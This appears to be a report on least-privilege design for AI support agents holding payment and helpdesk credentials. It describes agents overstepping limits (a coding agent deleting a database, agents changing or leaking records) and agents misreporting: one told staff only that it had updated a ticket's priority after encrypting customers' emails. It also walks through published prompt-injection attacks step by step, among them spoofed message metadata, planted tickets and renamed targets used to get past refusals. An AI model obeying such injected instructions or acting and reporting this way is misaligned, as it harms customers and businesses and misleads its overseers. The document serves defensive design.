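# Least-privilege design for AI agents that hold payment-processor or helpdesk credentials

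## What does an AI agent hold when it holds a payment or helpdesk credential?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or person should have only the permissions a task needs, and only for as long as the task lasts. Businesses now have to apply it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to pick the next action and ordinary software to carry it out. For example, an agent used for customer support reads customers' requests ("tickets") in a helpdesk system such as Zendesk, and looks up and refunds payments through a payment processor such as Stripe. For each service, it needs a credential, a secret that the service accepts as proof of authority.

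Suppose an online shop sells household goods. On an ordinary day, its support agent handles 400 tickets and issues about 40 refunds averaging $50, for a total of roughly $2,000. Shop policy limits each refund to $100, but at first this limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions.

### One refund, call by call

A customer writes that a $48 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent's software fetches the ticket through the helpdesk's API, the interface other programs use to call it, and presents an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a person allow an application to act for them without giving it their password. The person logs in, sees the permissions the application wants, and agrees, and the application receives a token. Each permission on the token is called a scope and has a name like tickets:read.

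The agent needs only one ticket here, but a scope covers a whole class of things. Auth0, which sells login and authorization software, gives the example of a scope that lets an application create tickets but can't limit it to one project's tickets. So a token that can fetch the lamp complaint can usually fetch the day's other 399 tickets too. The role of the employee who gave consent, meaning what they may do in the helpdesk, should narrow this access, because a well-designed API checks the user's own permissions as well as the grant. If an administrator gave consent, the role narrows it very little.

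Next the model reads the ticket, a step that uses no credential. Its input includes the customer's words and the shop's instructions, and it produces a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model. Many applications do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for calling the tools of outside services, and Stripe runs its own MCP server.

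To find the charge, the agent calls a general reading tool on that server. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists the tool as also covering customers, invoices, payouts and the account balance. How much of this the agent can see depends on its credential, here an API key, which is a long secret string that the software sends with every request. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system with an ordinary secret key can do anything in the account, including triggering payouts. A restricted key, which Stripe recommends for agents in particular, has a setting of none, read or write for each kind of resource. Stripe's *API keys* also describes the agent API key, a restricted key tagged as belonging to an autonomous AI system. Stripe has announced that from December 2026 its MCP server will refuse every other kind of key.

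The agent issues the refund through a general write tool. The call specifies a charge and, optionally, an amount. Stripe sends the money back to the original card, allows repeated partial refunds until the charge is fully refunded, and returns an error if the caller asks for more. The call doesn't have to include the ticket or the customer who wrote it, so the key that refunds the lamp can also refund any other charge in the account, up to its full value. If the shop granted broader write permissions, the agent can use the same tool to create coupons, edit customer records and cancel subscriptions. Under the default rules in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a refund made with an agent API key waits for a human reviewer. A shop that wants 40 refunds a day to go through unattended has to loosen or delete that rule.

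Finally, the agent replies to the ticket, which requires a scope for writing tickets. That scope is as coarse as the one for reading them, so it would usually let the agent send a message in the shop's name to anyone else with an open ticket.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". On the page reprinted in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of university lecture slides, they explain that fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer programs to audit when somebody asks who could have misused a given privilege.

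Saltzer and Schroeder also list complete mediation, which requires the system to check authority at every access to every object. They wanted designers to be skeptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier check. The shop's arrangement formally meets this requirement, because Stripe checks each call against the key's permissions. But the shop decided only once, when it created the key, that the agent may issue refunds, and each of the 40 daily refunds relies on that decision.

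The risk is an old one, which Hardy (1988) named in *The Confused Deputy*. He illustrates it with what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's operators gave a compiler, a program that translates other programs, permission to write files in the system directory where it was kept, so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler wrote optional debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

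The compiler had authority from two sources, the license and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify to the system which one it was using for each file. The shop's agent is in much the same position. A customer supplies a charge number, the agent passes it on, and Stripe issues the refund because the key is valid. Hardy also observes that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the license. That seems the most useful point for anyone who runs an agent. A program that summarizes tickets poses no threat to the shop's money until somebody adds a refund key, and it can then become a threat without any change to its code.

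Tymshare first addressed the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or declare whose authority it was using. This added complexity, and some applications soon needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are handles that both name an object and carry the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a handle for the output, and a user who has no handle to the billing file cannot direct anything into it. In the shop's case, each ticket would come with the right to refund that customer's charges and nothing else. Switching hats would work less well for the shop, because the compiler's programmers knew whom each write served, whereas a model that had mistaken a stranger's text for the shop's instructions would declare the shop's authority.

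### Why a valid key proves less when an agent uses it

Suppose the shop instead had a nightly script that refunds every order the warehouse has marked as returned. An unrestricted secret key would give the script far too much authority, but the code would limit how the script used it. The code contains one refund call and takes the amount from the order record, and an engineer can read it and know what the script will do tomorrow.

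An agent has no such safeguard. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) points out that two runs of an agent on the same prompt and data can produce different sequences of calls. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* argues that once the code no longer fixes the behavior, the credential's scope is one of the few constraints left. Auth0 sells a solution to this problem, so its claims deserve some skepticism, but the argument holds regardless of which product, if any, one buys.

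The agent also decides what to do next based on text that strangers wrote, which is hard to avoid in support work because the job is to read what strangers write. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that the agent reads, worded so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this as a variant of the confused deputy. In its scheme, authority passes from a human to the company that runs the agent, then to the agent, and then to the tools. An injected instruction comes in from a tool but, if the agent follows it, is carried out with the human's authority. The review gives the example of an email inbox, which the agent is authorized to read and which is also a source of hostile text. A ticket queue is the same kind of tool.

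For Surapani and colleagues, then, the question at each call is whether the right person authorized that particular action, within the scope they intended, and the agent's credential alone can't answer it. They acknowledge that none of the underlying principles is new, and they argue from the literature, without measurements. But their argument describes the lamp refund well. The key shows Stripe that the call came from software the shop trusts, but not whether the shop or the cardholder wanted the refund.

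### Theft, injection, persuasion and error

Money can leave the shop wrongly in four ways, and a defense against one may do nothing about another.

Someone who steals the credential can call Stripe from their own computer without involving the model, so the agent's instructions have no effect and only the limits that Stripe enforces still apply. For example, a thief with a key that can only read disputes can do nothing else with it. Refunds return to the original card, so a thief with a refund key profits only if they or a friend once bought something from the shop, though the shop loses the money either way. Auth0 notes that people can trick an agent into revealing a credential it has access to more easily than they can extract one from ordinary software.

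An attacker who injects an instruction can misuse the agent's key without stealing it. For example, a ticket might contain a fake note from the shop's billing team with an instruction to refund three unrelated orders. Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent this, because the agent itself makes the calls with a valid key.

Persuasion differs from a confused-deputy attack because the agent correctly treats the message as a customer's request. If a customer falsely claims that a lamp is broken, the agent may weigh the claim and grant a refund it should have refused. Human clerks make the same mistake. If the refund is $48, well within policy, no permission setting will catch it.

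Sometimes the agent makes a mistake. Stripe counts amounts in the smallest currency unit, so $48 is 4800, and a call that omits the amount refunds the whole charge. If a customer wanted money back for one item in a $600 order, that omission would refund all $600. Auth0 describes a support agent that is meant to give small goodwill refunds but whose only available scope, billing:write, allows refunds of any size. A user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, and the agent pays it. No attack is involved, and Auth0 notes that the refund record looks just like a legitimate one.

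Hiding the key better protects against theft, and screening tickets for planted instructions stops some injections, but neither helps when a customer lies or the agent makes a mistake. The main reason to start by reducing the agent's authority is that it limits the damage from all four problems, even though it prevents none of them.

### Where authority can be cut

A credential can restrict an agent's authority in one dimension and leave it unrestricted in all the others. The lamp refund shows how much authority this can leave the agent with.

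| Dimension | What the lamp refund needs | What a standing refund key and ticket token allow |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read a ticket, find a charge, refund it, reply | Every operation in each permitted class |
| Object | One ticket and one charge | All tickets and all charges |
| Amount | $48 | The full value of any charge |
| Frequency | Once | As often as the platform accepts calls |
| Duration | A few minutes | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it |
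| Whose authority | The shop's, for this customer's own order | The shop's, for anybody's order |

Ordinary keys and scopes restrict the operation fairly well but the object and the amount poorly. Auth0 wants permissions to match business rules and gives billing.refund.issue_under_50_usd as an example, but concedes that scopes shouldn't actually be written this way because there would be too many of them. The dollar limit belongs in a policy that software checks before each refund. Stripe also keeps amounts out of the key. Its approval rules can set conditions on the amount, the number of requests in a period and who is making the request.

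Refund limits need to cover both amount and frequency. If the shop enforced only its $100 limit on each call, an agent could still refund a $1,000 charge in ten calls, since Stripe accepts partial refunds until the charge is fully refunded. Even at one refund per ticket, 400 tickets at $100 each come to $40,000 in a day, twenty times the usual figure. Exposure, the most that misuse can cost before someone stops it, is roughly the largest refund multiplied by the refunds per hour and the hours until somebody notices.

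Credentials last for very different lengths of time. An API key works until someone revokes it. An OAuth session with Stripe's MCP server ends after 14 days, when the user has to authorize the client again, and Auth0 recommends tokens that last minutes. A short lifetime makes a stolen token less useful and keeps the agent from holding refund authority between tasks. It does little against an injected instruction, because the agent can act on it while the token is still valid.

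The easiest dimension to overlook is whose authority the agent uses. Stripe lets an agent act on behalf of an employee's user account through OAuth, or have its own access through an agent API key. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability, so an agent that works under an employee's name makes it harder to tell from the record who did what. Under either arrangement, the principal acts for the shop, not the customer. The customer who wrote the ticket has a claim on one order, but the Stripe key doesn't include that information. The shop has to add its own check, such as Auth0's suggested rule that the agent may refund an order only if it belongs to a customer with whom the agent has an active ticket.

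## What attacks on such agents have researchers demonstrated?

Since 2025, security researchers have published a series of attacks on agents that read messages from outsiders and have access to something valuable. An attacker can carry out most of these prompt injections without a password, simply by writing to the business as any customer can.

### A text message that created a Stripe coupon

On July 16, 2025, Rez Havaei, Rex Liu and Maximilian Li of General Analysis, a company that sells security tools for AI agents, described an attack on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app for its Claude model. According to *Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack*, an unsigned summary of their post, a business owner had connected Claude Sonnet 4 to two MCP servers, one for the owner's iMessage texts and one for Stripe, with an unrestricted secret key for the Stripe connection.

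The researchers first sent the business a friendly text that ended with a note asking Claude for a $50,000 coupon. Claude asked the owner to confirm instead of creating it. The researchers then read the public source code of the iMessage connector, which passes each text to the model with labels for the sender, the date and whether the owner wrote it. Nothing reliably separates those labels from the customer's words, so they wrote one long text that imitated a whole labeled conversation, in which the owner appeared to agree to the coupon and want it made without further questions. Claude created it. For the household goods shop, $50,000 equals 25 ordinary days of refunds.

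The apparent approval step in Claude's first response was only the model's reading of a conversation that the attacker could partly write. If the software itself holds every Stripe call until the owner clicks a button, an attacker can't approve a call by sending a text message.

Programmers criticized the set-up in *Claude Jailbroken to Mint Unlimited Stripe Coupons*, a thread that the user rhavaeis started on the forum Hacker News. One commenter noted that General Analysis advises against turning on automatic confirmation for risky tools and that it is off by default, so the attack seems to have depended on the owner turning it on. Others objected that General Analysis had invented the scenario and given the model full access to Stripe. One suggested treating the agent like any employee, who can issue up to a set amount alone and must ask someone before exceeding it. rhavaeis replied that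 the choice of Stripe was incidental, because Claude can't tell fabricated messages from real ones and so anyone who connects iMessage exposes every other connected tool.

That may be right about the model, but it doesn't address the objection about the key. If the key had lacked write access to coupons, Stripe would have rejected the call no matter how convincing the text was. An owner who wants Claude to create coupons would need a check on the amount, or an approval outside the model.

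Neither the summary nor the thread mentions a fix by Anthropic or Stripe, and one reader complained that it was unclear whether General Analysis had warned the two companies before publishing. In March 2026, Stripe engineer Andrew Bullen cited the attack in a conference talk as one of four cases behind the company's controls on its own agents. According to *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, a summary of the talk, his rule is that when an agent combines untrusted text with a sensitive action, a human should review the action.

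### Tickets that opened a database

General Analysis also attacked an agent that worked on support tickets directly in a database. Willison (2025) summarized the scenario on July 6 in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets, which are in a database hosted by Supabase. Cursor connects through Supabase's MCP server with a credential called service_role. This credential bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may see.

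Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes an attack in which a ticket contains the attacker's instructions for the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker can read.

According to Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, the customer in the scenario could only create their own tickets and messages, a human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables, and the agent could run any command on any table. The support worker's role already fit the agent's work, but the agent didn't use it.

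An attacker can make an agent leak data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three prevents the leak. An agent that can move money is easier to abuse, because a fraudulent coupon or refund doesn't require sending any data out. Bullen calls the remaining pair the "lethal bifecta".

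Supabase's server also has a read-only mode, which runs the agent's queries as a database user that can't write. In that mode, the agent could still have read the private data but couldn't have copied it into the ticket. A demonstration by TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business, shows why it matters that the database itself enforces the limit. Park (2026) introduced the attack in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* on May 27, 2026, and TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* gives the details.

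TrendAI simulated a software company whose agent reads support tickets from a database and replies in a comment thread that customers can see. The agent's database account could also read a table of login tokens and API keys. The agent connected through a ready-made MCP server advertised as read-only, though TrendAI doesn't explain how it was meant to post replies that way. The server tried to prevent writes by opening a read-only transaction before passing along whatever the agent sent. But the database accepts several commands in one message and the account had write permission, so the agent could close that transaction and then write to the database.

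The attacker planted a ticket that resembled an internal procedure. The agent followed it in two calls. The first read every token, and the second copied them all into the public thread, where the attacker could read the tokens by opening their own ticket.

Datadog, a monitoring company, had already published the server's flaw in August 2025, a month after the original server was retired. But Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, still offered a copy with more than 100,000 downloads. TrendAI reported the copy on January 28, 2026. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and then removed the package, which prevented new downloads but didn't affect copies that people were already running.

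Park argues that role-based access control, which assigns each role a set of tables and operations, doesn't help against such attacks, and says readers have almost certainly applied it to their agents. But it wasn't properly applied to this triage agent, which could read a table of tokens it had no reason to read. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* accepts that denying access to the table is the simpler remedy.

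In TrendAI's second demonstration, a triage agent needed only to set each ticket's priority but could write anywhere in the database. A planted ticket led it to encrypt every customer's email address with a passphrase chosen by the attacker. The agent then told staff only that it had updated the priority. TrendAI presents this as a write the agent's role allowed, which is true of the role it gave the agent. A database account limited to updating the priority field could not have changed the addresses.

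### Agents with access to every customer's record

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an attack on an agent more like the shop's. Sharbat works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. He and his colleagues replicated a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had promoted as an example. The replica ran whenever anyone emailed it. It could send email and look up customers in Salesforce, a system for managing customer records.

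The attacker wrote the email as a correction to the agent's instructions and asked it to send all account records to an outside address. The agent sent dozens of complete records, as many as fit in one message, without any employee's involvement. Sharbat describes exfiltrating the entire customer database. One email from a simplified replica can't establish that, though an attacker could presumably send more than one.

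Zenity reported the problem on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on April 24 and paid an $8,000 bounty. Sharbat believes, based on his own tests, that the fix is mainly a filter that recognizes injected instructions. It stopped his messages, but he expects other wordings to get through.

He also advises companies to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. A shop can't do this, since any customer may write in. Letting the agent reply only to the sender wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker was the sender. The agent needed a lookup that returned only the sender's record.

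Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, puts search results straight on the employee's screen without having the model read them, so instructions hidden in a customer record shouldn't reach the model. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes a way around this defense. The results stay in the conversation, and the model reads them when the employee asks a follow-up question. Zenity included the attack in AgentFlayer, its 2025 collection of attacks on business AI products.

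Many companies let customers open support cases without logging in, by email or through a public web form. The researchers filed four cases because their instructions didn't fit in one subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters. When an employee asked for the open cases and then asked what the first one was about, Einstein began overwriting every customer's contact details. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the new email addresses in the version shown by Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury belonged to a domain that the attacker controlled. A shop attacked this way would send its customers' order details to the attacker.

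Einstein can't change records by default, so the attack works only if an administrator has added an action for updating contacts, which takes two clicks. SecurityWeek reported that Zenity had found hundreds of Salesforce installations that turn incoming messages into cases, but an attacker can't change records this way in installations without the update action. Zenity calls the attack "0-click", although an employee has to ask two questions in the right order. They are ordinary questions, so the requirement probably doesn't protect anyone for long. Salesforce replied that its engineers knew of the problem but gave no date for a fix, and the attack still worked when Zenity published.

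### Attacks that use an employee's access

A helpdesk ticket can also do harm after it is copied into other software. Many companies copy tickets from Zendesk into Jira, where developers track their work. On August 1, 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published an attack on a developer who had connected Jira to Cursor. The attacker writes to a support address, the company's software copies the message into Jira, and the developer asks Cursor to handle the ticket.

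According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post about Jira tickets, Cursor refused a ticket's instruction to look for API keys but complied when the instruction used another name for the same strings, and it found a login token in the project's files. The post lists two ways to get such a token out. The agent can put it in a comment on the ticket, which may sync back to the helpdesk for the attacker to read, or in the address of a web request.

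In a second test, Cursor rejected several attempts before it found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer. The External-File Protection setting was on but didn't stop Cursor from reading them. Simakov had turned off automatic running as a precaution, so the demonstration stopped just before Cursor sent the credentials out. Zenity told the Cursor team on June 27, and three days later the team called it a known issue. The team advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content and to list sensitive files for exclusion, but announced no fix.

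In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published on June 19, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) showed how an outsider's request to Jira Service Management, Atlassian's helpdesk product, could take effect with an employee's access. The outsider submits a ticket, and an employee uses an AI tool to summarize it or perform another routine step. The tool acts on the outsider's text with the employee's permissions, which makes it a confused deputy.

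Agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist can find and call on one another. The security news site The Hacker News (November 2025) reported that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had found that hidden instructions could use this feature to copy company data, change records and gain further privileges. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* explains that an agent with few permissions can recruit one with more. An administrator who checked only the permissions of the agent that reads tickets would therefore underestimate what an attacker could do through a ticket.

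Costello says the behavior follows from default settings and "isn't a bug in the AI." AppOmni singles out the default that groups agents into teams. It recommends that companies isolate agents by duty and supervise their actions, which they can do without waiting for a patch.

### How much the evidence supports

Nearly everyone who published these attacks sells a defense against them. General Analysis ended its Stripe post with instructions for installing its own guard, and Zenity's *AgentFlayer* page offers a product demonstration. This commercial interest doesn't make the results false, and Microsoft and Docker both confirmed the findings researchers sent them. But it does affect which set-ups get tested, because sellers have much more reason to demonstrate an attack on an agent with a full-access key and automatic approval than to report how the same attack fares against a careful configuration.

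None of the researchers gives a success rate for an attack on a support agent. In the largest test, TrendAI used a planted passport image to make a document-processing agent leak other customers' records. TrendAI tried 200 hidden texts on each of 13 models, 2,600 runs in all, and plotted the outcomes without giving a total. Most major vendors had at least one model that leaked something, fully or partly, in response to at least one text, but a handful of successes would be enough to make that true. Park's description of the same attack as "reproduced across 13 frontier models" is a much stronger claim.

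The models the researchers name, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also more than a year old, and TrendAI acknowledges that newer models might refuse particular wordings. Refusals were already common, as Claude did not comply at first, Cursor refused several requests, and TrendAI needed seven versions of its encryption ticket.

Even an attack that rarely works can threaten a shop, because the attacker can keep filing tickets. If a planted instruction had a 1% chance of working and each try were independent, someone who sent 100 tickets would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Spread over a month, the tickets would add only three or four a day to a queue of 400. Failed attempts might alert staff, but only if somebody reads them.

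A more important gap for anyone designing permissions is that none of these researchers tested how often a ticket could make an agent refund the wrong charge when its key allowed only refunds. The shop's agent has to issue refunds, but in most of these attacks the agent did not need to perform the harmful action, so a fairly coarse restriction would have blocked it. The passport test comes closest to the refund case, because the agent did need the table it leaked from. For that case, TrendAI recommends a rule that limits the agent to the current customer's rows.

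The vendors' fixes didn't reduce any agent's authority either. Microsoft apparently filtered the hostile messages, and Docker withdrew a faulty package. The restrictions in the right-hand column below are up to whoever sets up the agent. Most are inferred from how the attacked agents were set up, since nobody has rerun the attacks with the restrictions in place.

| Attack | Authority beyond the task | Narrowest permission that would have stopped it |
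|---|---|---|
| Stripe coupon, General Analysis | Full control of the Stripe account | A restricted key with no write access to coupons |
| Supabase tickets, General Analysis | Any command on any table | The human support worker's role, limited to tickets and replies |
| Leaked tokens, TrendAI | Reading the token table | The same account with no access to that table |
| Encrypted addresses, TrendAI | Writing anywhere in the database | Permission to update only a ticket's priority |
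| Copilot Studio replica, Zenity | Reading every customer's account | Lookup of the sender's own record only |
| Salesforce Einstein, Zenity | Changing every customer's contact details | Read access to cases, with no update action |
| Jira ticket to Cursor, Zenity | Reading secrets in the project and elsewhere on the computer | Access only to project files that contain no secrets |
| Jira Service Management, Waizel and colleagues | The employee's access to other data | Access only to the request at hand |
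| ServiceNow Now Assist, AppOmni | Calling on agents with more permissions | No calls to agents outside its own duty |

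## What failures have been reported in deployed systems?

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far on systems they had built. Failures in working businesses are harder to study because outsiders mostly learn only what a company or security vendor chooses to tell them. The best-documented failure is Meta's, largely because Meta reported it to state attorneys general.

### The Instagram takeovers

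In March 2026, Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could reset passwords. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta said at launch that it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems. By the end of May, attackers were using the assistant to take over Instagram accounts.

Krebs on Security (2026) described the method from a video that pro-Iran hackers had posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's hometown. He requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him set a new password.

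404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* includes a message in which an attacker gives the assistant a target's username and the attacker's own email address, asks it to link the two, and promises to send the code. The message contained no hidden instructions. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, since Meta had given a chatbot the power to bypass the whole account recovery process.

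Attackers posted pro-Iranian images from the Obama White House account and the account of the Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind the video valued what they took at more than half a million dollars, but that is a seller's estimate.

On June 1, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone wrote on X that Meta had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts (Engadget, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, 2026). The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, citing TechCrunch).

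Meta's stronger denial, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot to hand out password*, was probably about a different flaw. In the quote, Meta says that there was "no breach of our systems" and that accounts remained secure. That would contradict the researchers in the same article, ZachXBT and Dark Web Informer, who said that criminals had tricked the assistant and were selling the stolen accounts on Telegram. The wording almost exactly matches a statement in TechRadar's *Been asked to reset your Instagram password* about a flaw that let outsiders trigger unwanted reset emails. TechRepublic's *Meta Calls for Calm Amidst Instagram Password Reset Panic* dates that statement to January 11, about two months before Meta launched the assistant.

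Meta gave the authorities a quite different account in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The company acknowledged that outsiders had exploited a vulnerability in its account recovery system. Users could ask the support tool to email them a reset link. The system should have checked that the address matched the one on the account, but because of a bug in "a separate code path" it sent the link to whatever address the person supplied. The attackers could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The hackers had also said that their method did not work on those accounts.

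The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of April 17 and a discovery date of May 31. SecurityWeek explains that the true number of hijacked accounts may be lower, because Meta counted some accounts that their owners may have reset themselves. Citing internal Meta documents seen by the New York Times, Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report that the flaw affected roughly 34,000 accounts. Attackers got into 20,000 of them and took over more than 3,500 usernames. The two counts agree on how many accounts attackers entered, and the other 14,000 may be accounts where a reset went out but nobody got in.

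The attackers averaged about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days from April 17 to May 31. They may have started earlier, as Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, according to a 404 Media report cited by Engadget.

### Whether the assistant was to blame

Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, placed more of the blame on the chatbot. He told Krebs on Security that bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

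Meta's explanation is more useful for designing permissions. A reset service that checked the address would have blocked the request however it was worded, whereas a more cautious model would have blocked only some wordings. But the assistant's design also seems partly at fault, because it let the assistant submit any address for any account. For an ordinary reset, the assistant only needed to supply the account name, and Meta's software could have taken the address from its own records. Some locked-out users have also lost their old email address and do need to link a new one, but that operation is much more dangerous and should have required a separate permission and its own proof of identity.

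If the shop's agent could edit customers' email addresses, a stranger could ask it to change the address on someone else's account.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, canceled the outstanding reset links, and promised to fix the check before relaunching. According to internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan, Meta decided to pause only this experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and leave the rest of its AI support running. Meta has a reason to continue, since it credits its support agents with a 30% rise last year in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts.

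### The agent that learned to please reviewers

The best-known story about a refund agent, in which a customer service agent granted unauthorized refunds to get good reviews, is much less well documented. It seems to have started as an example in a CNBC article about "silent failure at scale". Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates the article to March 1, 2026, and Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* credits it to the reporter Barbara Booth. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* attributes the phrase "silent failure at scale" to IBM and adds that the refunds went on for weeks before anyone noticed.

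*How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026), published on March 16, gives a fuller version. Amla is an executive at Kyndryl, an IT services company that IBM spun off in 2021, so his account is hardly independent confirmation. He says that a customer talked the agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review, and that the agent linked the refund to this good outcome and began granting refunds more freely.

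Nobody has named the company or said how much money was involved, so no company has responded and nobody can check the account. The reference to "weeks" is also doubtful. Virtuwise's summary of the CNBC article describes small AI errors in general growing over weeks or months, and Todd may have applied that remark to the refund agent.

The explanation is possible, but only if the system had features that the story doesn't mention. A language model doesn't change when a customer posts a review. For the agent to learn from reviews, somebody would have had to retrain the model on customer satisfaction or store past outcomes in a memory that the agent consults. The system would also have had to connect a public review with a particular refund. Even then, one refund and one review are very little to learn from, and they don't amount to the "correlation" that Amla describes.

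Two more ordinary explanations are possible. If the refund policy existed only in the agent's instructions, as the shop's $100 limit does at first, other customers could have persuaded the agent to ignore it, just as the first one did. Or the agent may have looked up similar past tickets before answering new ones, which would have turned one bad refund into a precedent without review. Either would have made the agent more generous over time, which an outsider could easily have mistaken for a desire for praise.

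Amla recommends writing the policy into software that blocks a payment above a threshold until a person approves it. This works whatever the cause, but only for refunds above the threshold. If the shop's agent started granting 80 refunds a day instead of 40, each for about $50, the extra refunds would cost $2,000 a day, or $28,000 in two weeks, and none would exceed the $100 limit.

### Refund stories with no source

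Two other refund stories can't be traced to any source, even an unnamed company, so a business should treat them as unverified. In one, Klarna, the Swedish payments company, is caught in a "refund spiral". In the other, a bot approves $127,000 in refunds.

Klarna did publicly change its mind about AI in customer service, which may be why its name became attached to such a story, but its complaint was about quality. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality, and that it would now invest in human support (Fortune, 2025).

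Binary Bourbon (2025), a blog, gives a far more detailed case study, in which a company's AI system approved 8,432 refunds outside its guidelines. The chief executive decided to honor them all, and every affected customer got an explanation and a 20% discount code. These details are a reason to doubt the story, even though they make it easier to believe. If it were true, more than eight thousand people would have received an email admitting that an AI system had refunded them by mistake, and some of them would probably have posted it online.

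Agents may still make bad refunds, but nobody can use these stories to estimate how often they do or how much those refunds cost.

### Credentials that reached too far

The other documented failures involve no refunds, but they do show what happens when a credential can do more than its job requires.

In August 2025, thieves stole OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat product for sales and support. Many businesses had connected Drift to the Salesforce accounts that held their support cases. Google's threat researchers reported that the thieves used the tokens to export data from these accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google said the theft may have affected more than 700 organizations. Salesloft and Salesforce then revoked Drift's tokens.

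The thieves queried Salesforce directly, so they didn't have to fool a model. Support cases were worth searching because customers paste passwords and keys into them when they ask for help. A token that can read tickets but not issue refunds can therefore still do harm. After a year at 400 tickets a day, the shop's token would give a thief about 146,000 tickets.

A coding agent deleted a database at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *AI agents behaving badly*, a collection of such incidents published by the accountancy body ICAEW in June 2026, describes the case. PocketOS was using Cursor, running on a Claude model, for system support. Founder Jeremy Crane watched the agent delete the data in nine seconds and could not stop it. The agent reportedly used an infrastructure token with broad permissions, though ICAEW does not mention this.

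When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied, "I violated every principle I was given." People have widely repeated this confession, but it's weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible account of its behavior whether or not the account is true. The rule the agent cited also doesn't fit the incident well, because it forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and doesn't mention databases. A token without permission to delete databases would have stopped the agent regardless of its rules.

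A written rule can also drop out of the model's context. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her email, but it started deleting her inbox. She had tested it on a small dummy inbox, and later explained that the real one was so large that the agent lost her instruction. The shop's $100 limit could disappear the same way during a long exchange with a customer.

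The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 an engineer let Amazon's coding assistant, Kiro, try to fix a problem by itself, and that Kiro disrupted a cloud-cost tracking system for 13 hours. Amazon replied, much as Meta had, that the cause was "a misconfigured role" and that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have done the same. Critics called this defensive. But if Amazon is right, the company discovered through the agent's use of the role that its permissions were too broad for any user, human or agent.

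The only source for the last two cases is NordLayer, a security company that found them with its own monitoring product, AI Scout. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* does not name the businesses involved.

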